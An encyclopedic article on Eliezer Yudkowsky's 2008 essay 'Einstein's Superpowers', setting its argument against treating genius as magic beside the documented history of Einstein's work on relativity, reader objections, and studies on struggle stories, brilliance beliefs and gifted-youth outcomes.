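# "Einstein's Superpowers": Yudkowsky's essay against treating genius as magic

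## The essay and its place in the quantum physics series

*Einstein's Superpowers* is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and theorist of artificial intelligence, published on 30 May 2008. Yudkowsky argues that people mistake Albert Einstein's fame for an equally great inborn gift, as though he had already been marked for greatness as a young patent clerk. He grants that Einstein was exceptionally able, but thinks that anyone who looks closely at how Einstein worked can come to understand the steps, and that a few of these people might do comparable work.

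The essay first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Between 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky wrote several hundred posts there, which readers call the Sequences. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum on rationality, and moved the posts to it. Many of them, including this essay, later appeared in the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

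### Why a series on quantum physics has an essay on Einstein

The essay comes near the end of a series of posts on quantum mechanics that began on 9 April 2008. Quantum mechanics describes a particle as spread over many possible states at once, but measuring it gives only one result. The traditional account adds a rule, called "collapse", that the other possibilities vanish when the particle is measured. The many-worlds interpretation drops this rule and holds that every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the world, and that the observer branches too. In *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, his 2008 guide to the posts, Yudkowsky writes that many-worlds "wins outright given the current state of evidence" and that physicists should have settled the matter decades ago. Physicists still disagree about which interpretation is correct.

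Readers can follow the lesson Yudkowsky draws from that verdict without accepting it. In his telling, the physicists kept to the rules of science. They waited for an experiment to decide, and because none came, they stayed with the worse theory for most of a century. He concludes that the scientific method and good reasoning sometimes give different answers. By good reasoning he means Bayesian reasoning, which treats beliefs as probabilities and updates them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. For a Bayesian, the evidence in hand determines how strongly to believe something, whether or not anyone has run the decisive test. The scientific community insists on the test because it can't rely on every scientist to judge the evidence soundly. Someone who does judge it soundly can therefore know something before the profession is ready to accept it.

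An argument like that needs a case in which somebody did this and turned out to be right, and Einstein is Yudkowsky's case.

On the blog, the essay followed three posts, dated 27 to 29 May, on the "timeless physics" of the British physicist Julian Barbour. Barbour tries to build physics out of the relations between things alone, so that absolute positions, and eventually time itself, drop out of the equations. Yudkowsky warns his readers that these posts are speculative. In the essay, he says that he too used to think of Einstein as more than human, until he read Barbour's book *The End of Time* (1999). Barbour traced the history of Mach's principle, the idea that motion has meaning only relative to other matter, including controversies older than Ernst Mach. Einstein had known this history when he began. Barbour also wrote about all of Einstein's work as if it were perfectly understandable,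 including the place where, in Barbour's opinion, Einstein had failed to apply his own methods. Yudkowsky calls this "seeing through" Einstein, by which he means understanding the work well enough that each step looks ordinary.

Yudkowsky writes that he thought he heard Barbour "very quietly shouting" between the lines, and then sets out the shout in full, beginning "What Einstein did isn't magic, people!" In March 2013 he added a note to the post saying that Barbour never said this, that the words are not in Barbour's book, and that nobody should attribute them to him. The book version of *Einstein's Superpowers* keeps the note without its date. Yudkowsky also suspects that colleagues once sneered at Barbour for thinking himself an Einstein. Barbour's manner gave Yudkowsky the idea, but Barbour shouldn't be counted as a physicist who endorsed it.

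In the book, the essay is the thirteenth of fourteen pieces in the part called *Science and Rationality*, and the posts on timeless physics no longer lead into it. It follows "My Childhood Role Model", where Yudkowsky measures Einstein against an ideal reasoner, and precedes "Class Project", a story about a school of the future whose teacher is appalled that anyone would aim to do only as well as Einstein. Einstein needed ten years for general relativity, which the teacher calls "Too slow!" A reader of the blog would probably have taken the essay as a defence of people like Barbour, who go on from where Einstein stopped, but in the book it reads more like one stage in an argument that Einstein's standard is too low.

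### Finding a law with very little data

The essay also keeps a promise Yudkowsky made in *Einstein’s Speed*, published nine days earlier, on 21 May. That post is about how Einstein reached general relativity, the theory of gravity he completed in 1915. Towards the end, Yudkowsky raises the possibility that the feat "took superpowers beyond the reach of ordinary mortals". He says the biases behind that thought would need a separate post, and adds only a guess that about six thousand potential Einsteins are alive today.

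The earlier post raises a real puzzle. Around 1910, almost nothing astronomers had observed contradicted Newton's theory of gravity. The exception was Mercury, whose perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves forward slightly every century. A small part of that movement had no explanation. One unexplained number isn't enough to determine a new set of equations, because endless small changes to Newton's theory would fit it equally well. Yet Einstein arrived at equations that have held up ever since.

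Yudkowsky's answer is that Einstein looked mostly at the other laws of physics, and hardly at gravity, and asked what those laws had in common. Einstein had based his 1905 theory of special relativity on the idea that nobody shut in a room can tell how fast the room is moving, and concluded that absolute speed should have no place in the laws. He then tried to get rid of absolute acceleration in the same way. He had another clue in the well-known fact that the mass that makes a body hard to push always exactly equals the mass on which gravity pulls, which is why heavy and light things fall alike. This equality is a coincidence in Newton's theory, but it has to hold if a falling body is coasting along the straightest path through curved spacetime. The new law also had to agree with special relativity, conserve energy and momentum, and be simple.

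In terms of probability, Einstein began with a prior (a spread of belief held before seeing new evidence) over *kinds* of law. The known laws had taught him which kinds to expect, which ruled out most possible hypotheses before he used any measurement of gravity. Yudkowsky compares this to learning the alphabet in which physics is written. Einstein was still working from data that every physicist had, but he got more out of it. To show how much more, Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists keep the ether (the medium that was supposed to carry light) and add one correction after another as clocks and telescopes improve. When they finally reduce the corrections to Einstein's equations, they assure each other that nobody could have guessed the answer from Mercury alone.

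Yudkowsky had quantified this idea in September 2007, in *Einstein's Arrogance*. That post opens with the 1919 eclipse expeditions, on which Arthur Eddington set out to test whether the Sun bends starlight as general relativity predicts. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted his theory. Einstein answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct."

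To see why this might not be arrogance, suppose there are 100 million possible theories, all equally likely at the start, and one is true. The odds on the true one are then 1 to 99,999,999. A "bit" of evidence is an observation twice as likely if a theory is true as it is if the theory is false, so each bit doubles the odds:

*odds afterwards = odds before × 2^(number of bits)*

Twenty bits multiply the odds by about a million, but about a hundred of the 100 million theories would pass a test that strict, so the true one would still have only a 1% chance. Twenty-seven bits multiply the odds by about 134 million, which brings them to 1.34 to 1, a probability of 57%. It first makes sense to single out one theory as more likely true than not at this point. Another seven bits bring the probability above 99%.

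Finding the right theory takes most of the evidence, and becoming nearly certain of it takes comparatively little more. Yudkowsky thinks that if Einstein had enough evidence to find the equations, he most likely had enough to be sure of them, since it would be a strange coincidence for his evidence to fall between those two amounts. The same holds if the equations came to him as a hunch, because a hunch that reliably picks the right answer from many possibilities must also draw on evidence.

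Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe their theory is right and most are wrong, so Einstein may have been a lucky draw from the same process. This seems to be a serious problem for the argument, because the calculation starts from the fact that Einstein was right. A bystander in 1919 didn't have that fact and saw only a confident theorist, and confident theorists are common. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky concedes that the famous theorists are the ones who guessed well, but replies that the space of theories is too large for Einstein to have succeeded by chance and that he "won several times in a row". That is a fair answer to the charge of pure luck, but it doesn't cover a middle case, in which good principles bring a theorist close to the truth and something else has to decide among the remaining theories.

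### What Einstein actually did

Historians have found more or less the middle case. Yudkowsky wrote in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein carried out a chain of reasoning from his armchair over several years "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence" to correct. Historians can check this claim because many of Einstein's letters and working notes survive.

John Norton, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has spent years on those notes. Norton (2007), in *How Did Einstein Think?*, finds that both theories of relativity came from a sudden insight or two and a great deal of systematic search. Special relativity took seven years or more. Einstein spent most of that time, Norton (2016) recounts in *How Einstein Did Not Discover*, trying to rewrite the theory of electricity and magnetism so that it no longer needed an ether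 at rest. He worked for a long time on one version, in which light leaves its source at a fixed speed relative to the source, but it failed. The idea that made him famous, that observers moving relative to each other disagree about which events happen at the same time, came only in the last weeks. Norton describes the whole process as "lengthy, mundane investigations, pursued with tenacity and discipline". He is impatient with the popular version, in which a boy imagines chasing a beam of light and the rest follows, and thinks Einstein succeeded because he knew so much.

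This partly supports Yudkowsky's account and partly weakens it. Maxwell's equations, which Einstein spent those years working on, summarized the results of a vast number of experiments, so he was drawing on old data. But his work had little in common with sitting in an armchair and deciding how a universe ought to be.

General relativity began in 1907, when Einstein realized that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. By 1912 he saw that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which he had never properly learned. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, found him the tools and worked through them with him. Using Einstein's notebook from that time, Janssen and Renn (2004) show in *Untying the Knot* that he had the equations of general relativity some three years before the final publication. He put them aside because they seemed to him to fail on physical grounds. In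 1913 he and Grossmann published a different set, called the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory after the first word of the paper's title. Its equations lacked general covariance, the property Einstein had been hoping for, which means keeping the same form in every system of coordinates.

Einstein immediately tested the new theory on Mercury. Janssen and Renn, who edited the surviving scratch pages, tell the story in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021). Newton's theory left about 43 seconds of arc per century of the planet's perihelion motion unexplained (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated what the *Entwurf* theory would add and got 1,821 seconds. Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to this figure. They had made the Sun ten times too heavy, and because the formula squares the Sun's mass, their answer was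 a hundred times too large. Besso seems to have spotted the mistake first. The corrected value was 18 seconds, less than half of what they needed.

Einstein kept quiet about the 18 and went on with the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn think this was perfectly rational, since a theory that really gave 1,800 would have been dead, whereas one that explains part of a gap is merely disappointing. He gave it up in the autumn of 1915, and on 28 November he set out his reasons in a letter, *To Arnold Sommerfeld* (1915), to a fellow physicist:

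- He had proved that the gravitational field in a steadily rotating system does not satisfy the equations. He had wanted to treat the forces felt on a turning body as a kind of gravity, and the theory did not allow it.
- Mercury's perihelion came out at 18 seconds where astronomers had about 45.
- A mathematical argument of the year before, which he had thought singled out his equations, turned out to let almost any equations through.

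Einstein lost confidence in the old theory and returned to general covariance. On 18 November 1915 he told the Prussian Academy that the new theory explained the missing 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's perihelion. In December he wrote to Besso that this agreement and the general covariance pleased him most (Einstein 1915).

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised Einstein's detour of 1913 to 1915, and Mercury's part in ending it, in the comments under *Einstein's Speed*. Yudkowsky replied, "Correction accepted," and added that Einstein was not even close to being a perfect Bayesian. But the book still has Einstein leaving the Mercury data alone until the end.

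Yudkowsky's picture of an unbroken chain of reasoning that observation merely confirmed at the end is false. Einstein went badly wrong for more than two years, and by his own account an observation helped him correct the mistake. Yudkowsky's sentence about mistakes is almost defensible if read very literally. Einstein needed no further experiment, because the problem with Mercury's orbit was known before he was born, and two of his three reasons for giving up his earlier theory were faults he found by thinking. Nor did that theory's wrong result for Mercury change his mind on its own, since he had known about it since 1913.

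The damage to *Einstein's Arrogance* is arguably worse. By the spring of 1913, Einstein had worked with both the right equations and the *Entwurf* ones. On the essay's own illustrative figures, narrowing 100 million theories to two takes all but one of the roughly 27 bits needed to single out the right one. Einstein had therefore nearly finished the search, but he still had only an even chance of choosing correctly, and he chose wrongly. He had found the true theory and was not sure of it at all. What confidence he had went to the false one, though Norton describes these as years of "hesitation and doubt". The Einstein of 1914 is quite a good example of the theorist Hanson had in mind.

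The claim about narrowing the search still holds, and it was the more interesting one. Principles drawn from the rest of physics brought Einstein within a step or two of the answer, with almost no help from new measurements of gravity. Norton's account of the ending even somewhat supports Yudkowsky, since it says Einstein repaired the theory by writing down the mathematically simplest equations, which he had distrusted three years before. Einstein came to think that the observations had mattered little. In a 1952 letter that Janssen and Renn quote, he told Max Born that the equations would be convincing even if all three classic tests had failed. That is hard to reconcile with the heart palpitations he had when his calculation for Mercury came out right.

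*Einstein's Superpowers* argues against treating genius as magic, and the corrected history supports that argument better than Yudkowsky's original account does. Deducing the law of gravity from an armchair without a false step would be about as close to a superpower as a physicist could get. But the notebooks show that Einstein borrowed his mathematics from a friend, got the mass of the Sun wrong, and discarded the right answer, then took years to return to it. Norton says he used "tools available to all of us", though that doesn't mean many people could have done as much with them.

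The mathematician David Hilbert, who was seeking the same equations in November 1915, congratulated Einstein on the Mercury calculation and wished that he could calculate as fast. Einstein did not mention that he had done much the same calculation with Besso two years earlier, and historians know of it only because Besso kept the pages. Janssen and Renn still find the speed impressive, because the new calculation differed from the old in important ways. A few months later Einstein complained in a letter to a friend that Hilbert's papers had a style of "creating the impression of being superhuman by obfuscating one's methods".

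## The argument that genius is not magic, and readers' objections

*Einstein’s Superpowers* is a loose piece of writing, and partway through Yudkowsky stops to admit, "I'm not phrasing this well." It does contain an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People treat Einstein as sacred. They talk as if he and Newton had powers outside the ordinary run of things, and Yudkowsky says he once did so himself without thinking. He calls the separate realm where they place such figures the "sacred magisterium". A person can set out to become a professor or a chief executive, but nobody is supposed to be able to set out to become Einstein.
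2. The crackpot who compares himself to Einstein shares this error with the people he offends. The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote a joke scoring system for eccentric theories, the Crackpot Index. It gives 10 points for each favourable comparison of oneself to Einstein, and 30 for suggesting that Einstein in his later years was groping towards one's own ideas. Yudkowsky thinks crackpots make the comparison because they believe that Einstein had magic and that they have it too. Now suppose a bright young physicist admires Einstein's work but hopes to do better. Anyone who is shocked by this also believes in the magic, and only denies that the young physicist has any.
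3. The error comes from confusing social status with research potential. Einstein's status is enormous, and people tend to explain what others do by their character and not by their circumstances. So they project his fame backwards and imagine that he always had a potential "as rare as his fame". To claim potential then sounds like claiming his rank.
4. Einstein differed from equally gifted people whom nobody remembers in his choice of problem, his angle of attack and his years of persistence. Yudkowsky recalls hearing the phrase "just another Jewish genius", a dismissal of someone brilliant at a young age who never did much that mattered. He says Einstein would have ended up as one if he had chosen a lesser problem, given up, or come second.
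5. Nobody who met Einstein before he published his papers would have seen an "aura of destiny" about him. Yudkowsky's point is that the aura was not hidden. It did not exist, and Einstein did not need it.
6. Seeing through a genius takes work. Declaring that Einstein is mundane achieves nothing if his physics still looks like magic to the speaker. Yudkowsky compares this to announcing that consciousness must reduce to neurons without any idea how: "It's true, but it doesn't solve the problem."

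Yudkowsky does not say that Einstein was ordinary. To call him "an ordinary bloke oversold by the media" would, he writes, be going much too far. When an imaginary reader objects that surely not everyone can become Einstein, he agrees, at least for "the modern world". (He is a transhumanist, someone who hopes that technology will raise human abilities, and he thinks the shortage of such potential looks like a fixable problem.)

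His conclusion is therefore narrower than the title suggests. Many brilliant people achieve little, so a claim to be as clever as they are is an ordinary one that others can assess. It doesn't follow that any particular person who makes the claim is likely to succeed. A young physicist who hopes to outdo Einstein will almost certainly fail, and someone can say so because nearly everybody fails, without believing that genius is magic. Yudkowsky pairs the crackpot with the scandalized onlooker and leaves out this kind of skeptic.

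Yudkowsky also claims, with hardly any argument, that awe stops people from learning. The claim appears mainly in the line he imagined for Barbour, that if you looked at how Einstein worked "instead of falling to your knees and worshiping him", you might be able to do it too. The essay's last lines repeat the claim without arguing for it. Elsewhere he makes a different complaint, that awe is mistaken and makes people scornful of the ambitious.

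### Auras and results

The early replies on Overcoming Bias were unenthusiastic. One reader who liked the post said that an author who returned to those first five comments might well have given up. A commenter wrote that being Einstein was a combination of luck and being born at the far end of several distributions, and asked what the point of the post was. Another answered that Yudkowsky probably believed he could produce results as world-changing as Einstein's, and wanted to dispel the idea that such results take extraordinary talent so that nobody could accuse him of claiming special genius.

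Yudkowsky more or less says this himself in the essay. He is writing, he explains, because he has "a genuinely important problem", meaning making advanced artificial intelligence safe, and because he often meets people who ask to see his aura of destiny. His stake in the conclusion is a reason to check the steps more carefully, especially the one about the young Einstein, but it doesn't make them false. That step holds up reasonably well. Another commenter pointed out that Einstein could not get an academic position in 1905, and that for a time before he joined the patent office he could not get any job.

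Some readers cared only about results, and one wrote, "I just want to see your damn results!" Another would listen to anyone with a method for matching Einstein, but only after that person had produced insights of the same calibre and experts had recognized them. This is a sensible standard for accepting a finished theory, but it is much less useful to a department or donor deciding whether to back someone at the start. The essay is about people at that stage, as Einstein was in 1904, when he was a patent clerk with little to show.

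A commenter who hired software engineers said they would, given the choice, pick the candidate with an aura of destiny, because auras are "Bayesian evidence for greatness" and hard to fake. Yudkowsky's view of Einstein is compatible with auras being evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all future great researchers strike people as destined for greatness, and that one in fifty of everyone else does too. Seeing an aura then multiplies the odds of greatness by 25, while not seeing one only cuts them roughly in half. With figures like these, an employer would be right to notice an aura, and the people who asked Yudkowsky for his would be wrong to treat its absence as decisive. The claim that auras are hard to fake is more doubtful, because crackpots usually have a sense of destiny too.

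Another complaint was about Yudkowsky linking the words "humanly impossible" to his AI-box experiment, in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk people into releasing it. By keeping his method secret, the complaint went, he was building the kind of mystique the post attacked.

### Following the steps and finding them

One commenter under *Einstein's Superpowers* described a smaller version of Yudkowsky's experience with Barbour's book. The commenter had been in awe of the brightest student in a first-year physics class until the two attended the same problem session, where the student thought out loud. "All he was doing was thinking," the commenter wrote. The student really was that bright, but no step in his reasoning was magical, and for a moment what he did seemed perfectly normal. The commenter added that they weren't suddenly able to do physics the way he did.

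That admission matters, because following somebody's steps is much easier than finding them. One reader remarked that special relativity as textbooks present it feels obvious in hindsight. Another pointed out that learning calculus from a teacher is far easier than inventing it. If seeing through Einstein only meant being able to follow him, every physics graduate would have done it, and it would not be worth an essay. Yudkowsky seems to mean something more demanding. He was shocked that Barbour criticized Einstein for not applying his own methods. Somebody who can find such a lapse can use those methods where Einstein left no answer to copy. Few people could do that, and whether Barbour has done it depends on whether his physics is right.

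Close study does not always remove the awe, either. Lee Smolin, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, has studied the papers of Galileo, Kepler, Maxwell, Bohr and others. In *Einstein, storyteller*, he judges them extremely good scientists, but no different in kind from the best of his own contemporaries. He makes exceptions only for Einstein and Newton, and after many years of study he still finds Einstein's ability to get to the heart of things "incomprehensible". Norton, by contrast, stresses that Einstein had "no magic wand" and read the same textbooks and journals as every other scientist of his day.

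Norton and Smolin may not strictly disagree, since Norton is discussing Einstein's tools and Smolin his skill in using them. Smolin is still an awkward case for Yudkowsky, because he has done what the essay asks, at least for the published papers, and remained in awe. But he also calls Einstein's ability "unerring", which is hard to accept given the two years Einstein spent on the *Entwurf* theory.

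The first commenter in 2008 doubted that the lesson would help anyone else, and suggested that very intelligent people tend to underestimate how exceptional they are and so become too optimistic about everybody else. The same commenter asked whether choosing the right problem might itself be part of the talent. In 2012, when LessWrong readers were rereading the old posts in order, a commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein’s Superpowers* made a sadder version of the point, accepting that removing the reverence is correct but saying it "will bring me no closer to achieving Einstein-level productivity".

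Later readers often met the essay in a shortened form that strengthens this objection. The 2012 rerun opened with a two-sentence summary, and *Rationality Reading Group* (2016), a guide for people working through the book together, has nearly the same one. Both say that people acquire superpowers by seeing "with a sudden shock" that they are normal, but omit the choice of problem, the years of work, and the warning that nobody can see through Einstein just by announcing it. Someone who read only the summary might reasonably think the shock was enough. The essay still has readers, and a group at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue connected with LessWrong, linked to it for a meeting in March 2025.

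### Whether awe gets in the way of learning

Readers also disagreed about how common the awe is. One had heard university physics professors in their fifties speak of Einstein as if he were superhuman. Another wondered whether the awe was an American habit, since the English, in this reader's experience, admire great scientists but still think of them as human. The 2012 commenter thought American popular culture goes too far the other way by preferring Thomas Edison and hard work to innate intelligence.

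There is some evidence for each view. Lin-Siegler, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Even Einstein Struggled*, quote a school physics textbook that describes Einstein as "the most different from any other men". But *Out of the Lab and Into the World* (2022), a study of press profiles of scientists, found that 63% of the profiles in the *New York Times* and 67% of those in *The Scientist* mentioned overcoming struggles, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps people revere a few very famous scientists and not scientists in general. That would fit Yudkowsky's account, in which reverence follows status.

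In 2008 a commenter mentioned research in which children praised for being clever tried less hard afterwards than those praised for working hard. Lin-Siegler and colleagues later tested a related idea with 402 ninth- and tenth-grade pupils, most from low-income families, at four American high schools. Within each class, they randomly gave each pupil one of three sets of stories about Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday. One set described how the scientists failed at problems and tried again. Another described hardships in their lives, such as poverty or fleeing the Nazis. The third listed their discoveries and prizes, much as textbooks do. The researchers compared science grades from the six weeks before the stories with those from the six weeks after.

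They measured each grade against the average for the pupil's class, in standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely scores spread):

| Stories | Pupils | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in research | 131 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Hardships in life | 136 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Achievements | 135 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

After adjusting for earlier grades, pupils who read about either kind of struggle did better than those who read about achievements. The effect was small (p = 0.04), and most of it came from a fall in the achievement group's grades. Neither struggle group improved by more than chance could explain. The achievement group also started highest, so its grades were likely to fall somewhat anyway. Because every pupil read stories of some kind, the experiment can't separate a benefit of reading about struggle from harm from reading about achievements. The university's announcement,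 Teachers College, Columbia University's *Learning About Struggles of Famous Scientists May Help Students Succeed*, reports that the struggle readers "significantly" improved their grades, which is a stronger claim than the paper's tests support.

Other details fit Yudkowsky's idea badly. The stories changed none of the five measures of belief and motivation, though they should have changed what pupils believed about intelligence and effort if awe discourages people by persuading them that they lack the gift. Stories about Einstein's difficult childhood worked as well as stories about his difficulties with physics, although only the latter describe how he worked. The benefit went to pupils with low grades, and the researchers found no effect on those who were already doing well, who are presumably closer to the readers Yudkowsky had in mind. In interviews with half the pupils, however, those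 who had read about research failures felt connected to an average of 1.9 of the three scientists, compared with 1.4 for those who had read about achievements. Lin-Siegler and colleagues suspect that this connection explains the effect on grades, but they did not test it.

An earlier experiment in Taiwan, which they also describe, supports the idea better. It compared stories about the struggles of Galileo, Newton and Einstein with stories about achievements and with extra physics teaching. Pupils who read about achievements tended to describe scientists as innately gifted. The struggle stories interested pupils who had cared little for science and helped them with complex problems, while the extra teaching did neither.

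Later studies have mostly asked different questions instead of repeating the New York experiment. In *Reading Struggle Stories of Role Models Can Improve Students' Growth Mindsets*, Du, Yuan and colleagues (2021) gave 260 Chinese students five short stories about famous Chinese scientists in a single session. On a scale from 3 to 18, where higher scores mean a stronger belief that intelligence is fixed, students who read about struggles averaged 7.8 and those who read about achievements averaged 10.7. The difference was large and appeared among undergraduates and graduates, but not high-school pupils. However, the students answered the questions right after reading, and every struggle story ended by crediting the scientist's success to effort, so some students may have just repeated the lesson. The study did not look at grades.

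Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Scientists Are Equal*, came closest to isolating the effect of Einstein's name, in three experiments described in Penn State's *Sorry, Einstein*. In the first, 176 people read the same account of a scientist's struggles, but half thought it was about Einstein and half about Edison. Those who thought it was about Einstein were more likely to attribute his success to natural brilliance, and were less motivated to complete a set of maths problems. In the second, with 162 people, readers did better on the problems when the story was about an invented "Mark Johnson" than when it was about Einstein. The third, with 288 people, compared all three names. Reading about Edison raised motivation relative to reading about Johnson, while reading about Einstein lowered it.

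This is probably the best evidence that awe of Einstein in particular does harm, though doing a few maths problems just after reading is very different from a career in physics. It is discouraging for anyone who hopes to dispel the awe by telling people that Einstein struggled too, because these readers had just been told so, and his name still made them think of inborn brilliance. Yudkowsky would presumably not be surprised, given what he says about merely declaring Einstein mundane.

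The belief in brilliance may also affect who enters a field. Women earned 54% of American doctorates in molecular biology in 2011 but are scarce in some of the humanities, so a general divide between science and other subjects can't explain where they are missing. Leslie, Cimpian and colleagues (2015), in *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines*, asked academics how much success in their own discipline depends on a gift that can't be taught. Women were rarer in the disciplines where that belief was stronger. A comparison between disciplines can't establish that the belief keeps women out, or show whether people who do enter learn less because of it. But it suggests that if awe does harm, much of the harm may come before people start studying work like Einstein's.

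The stories in all these experiments show students that great scientists worked hard, whereas Yudkowsky wants people to study how Einstein chose and approached his problem, until the reasoning looks ordinary. A few pages of biography could hardly do that. Teachers still use such stories, and *DataVersify* (2026), a programme that teaches biology students to handle data, includes scientists' accounts of their obstacles because such accounts "may motivate" students to stay in science. Some recent research is closer to Yudkowsky's interest in method, though it doesn't use stories about great scientists. In one experiment in *A strategic mindset predicts and promotes effective learning and academic performance* (2025), researchers told secondary-school pupils that successful learners don't just put in long hours but also keep asking themselves questions such as "How can I learn even better?"

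## How much depends on talent, and who may aim high

Yudkowsky thinks that brilliant people usually aren't held back by a lack of ability. If they were, teaching them to ask better questions wouldn't take them far. He suspects in *Einstein's Superpowers* that what separates the forgotten ones from Einstein "is no innate defect of brilliance". In *Einstein's Speed*, he uses the same idea to guess that about six thousand potential Einsteins were alive. He doubted that a potential world-class genius needs a level of general intelligence, or *g*, rarer than one in a million. Psychologists use *g* to mean the statistical factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The world had about 6.7 billion people in 2008, so one in a million is more than six thousand people.

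Yudkowsky called this "a random number" and gave no evidence for it.

### Counting potential Einsteins

Commenters on the essay put the rarity of Einstein's intelligence anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in ten million. One who leaned towards the low end noted that exceptional teenagers don't all go into science. Judging by a national scholarship programme, this commenter picked out the three smartest students at their large high school. One went to work in Google's IT department, another was heading for art school, and the third was not in physics or maths either.

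Another commenter showed how somebody can be one in a billion without being fantastically rare in any single respect. Take one person in a thousand for *g*, one in a thousand for the endurance to use it on hard work, and one in a thousand for luck, including the luck of becoming a physicist at all. If the three are independent, the chances multiply:

*1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000*

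About seven people alive in 2008 would have had all three, while 6.7 million would have matched them in intelligence. The commenter concluded that Einstein's level of *g* was unlikely to be extremely rare. The calculation can't establish that, because one in ten million for ability and one in a hundred for everything else would also give one in a billion.

The answer changes a great deal if the factors are correlated. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a hundred of the very able also has the endurance, because people work longer at what they are good at, and that one in ten of those finds a place in physics, because schools and universities look for them. The product is then one in a million, or about 6,700 people, a thousand times as many as before. The world has far fewer than 6,700 Einsteins, so something else would have to be scarce.

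The psychologist Gilles Gignac made a similar estimate using measured correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *The number of exceptional people*, a summary of his article, reports that intelligence has almost no correlation with conscientiousness (−0.03) or emotional stability (0.07), but that those two traits are moderately correlated with each other (0.42). About one person in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above average on a given trait, close to the commenter's one in a thousand. If the traits were independent, about one person in 400 million would score that high on all three. Andrei (2025) reports Gignac's estimate as one in 20 million.

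Most of that twentyfold difference comes from the link between conscientiousness and stability. If conscientiousness is a fair stand-in for endurance, the commenter was about right to multiply the first two factors. Including luck in the multiplication is more doubtful, because clever and hard-working people tend to attract teachers, jobs and useful friends. Einstein was lucky to befriend Grossmann, but they met as students at a good technical university, which Einstein first had to get into.

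In *Giftedness and Genius: Crucial Differences*, the psychologist Arthur Jensen also models exceptional achievement as a product of several traits, each normally distributed. Someone who scores 9 for ability and 9 for persistence gets 81, and someone equally able who scores 3 for persistence gets 27. That fits Yudkowsky's "just another Jewish genius" rather well. But extra ability also multiplies the effect of the other traits, so Jensen's model gives no reason to think that ability stops mattering once a person has enough of it.

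### Whether choosing well is itself a talent

All these calculations treat ability as separate from the choice of problem and the years of work. The essay's first commenter doubted that they can be separated. Einstein could have taken wrong turns or worked on unimportant problems, but perhaps he himself "was the reason why none of those things happened", because he was clever enough to choose well, see the value in persisting, and get there first. In that case, several of the things Yudkowsky listed as alternatives to Einstein's talent were parts of it.

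This is the most serious objection to the essay. Yudkowsky's best answer is his account of why people choose problems badly. When asked for an important problem, they name the first one that comes to mind, such as global warming or string theory (his examples from 2008). They overlook the most important problems because those look impossible, and they don't work on them long enough to find out otherwise. These sound like habits, which people can change. But he names nobody who learned to choose problems well by changing them, and the willingness to give up an easier life for years may be a matter of temperament, as inborn as intelligence is.

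Einstein's later career gives the essay some support. As two commenters recount, he spent his last decades trying to unify gravity and electromagnetism in a classical theory, which most leading physicists rightly thought was a dead end, though he was still brilliant and persistent. One of the commenters notes that his early successes mostly started from results nobody could yet explain, such as the photoelectric effect, whereas the later project started from general principles and a dislike of quantum mechanics. If he had an inborn gift for choosing problems, he still chose badly for thirty years. The gift may have faded with age, but it seems at least as likely that his way of choosing suited the physics of 1905 better than the physics of 1935, which would mean that part of what looks like talent was timing.

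### What studies of gifted people can show

Psychologists can't test how Einstein would have done on a different problem, but they can study how well early ability predicts achievement among very able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, gave children of about twelve or thirteen a university entrance test and followed them into adulthood. Even within the top 1%, the highest scorers later earned more doctorates and patents than those who had only just qualified. One follow-up covered 320 people who had scored at about the one-in-10,000 level, and they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate.

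That is evidence against any threshold in the range the study covers. The study can't test Yudkowsky's threshold, because only about three of 320 people at the one-in-10,000 level would be one in a million. A doctorate is also a much smaller achievement than general relativity.

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets on 34,839 leading adult performers in science, music, sport, chess and other fields. It reports that the best young performers and the best adult performers are nearly 90% different people.

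The figure is easy to misread because it counts the people who belong to both groups as a share of everyone who belongs to either. Suppose 1,000 of 105,000 young athletes compete internationally as juniors (round numbers chosen to fit the review's percentages). Of these 1,000, 18%, or 180, go on to compete internationally as adults, along with 463 who never did so as juniors. Only 180 of the 1,463 people in either group are in both, so 88% are in only one. Most of the adult internationals did not compete internationally as juniors, but a junior international had an 18% chance of reaching the top, while everyone else had less than half of 1%. Güllich and colleagues make this comparison too, and put the odds for junior internationals at 49 times those for the rest.

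They also use 2,329 people from the precocious youth study, and report that children in the top 1% for ability and adults in the top 5% for salary are 99% different people. Readers can learn very little from this figure, because the second group is five times as large as the first. Even if every gifted child became a top earner, the groups would be 80% different. If a fifth of them did, which is four times the average rate, the groups would still be about 97% different. Salary is also a poor measure of discovery.

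More surprisingly, the review claims that among the very best, those who start stronger tend to peak lower. It compares 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, and finds that the laureates' papers had less impact in their early years. In a comparison of 24 chess players, those who had ranked in the world's top three peaked 48 rating points higher than those who had ranked fourth to tenth, but had been rated 62 points lower at age 14.

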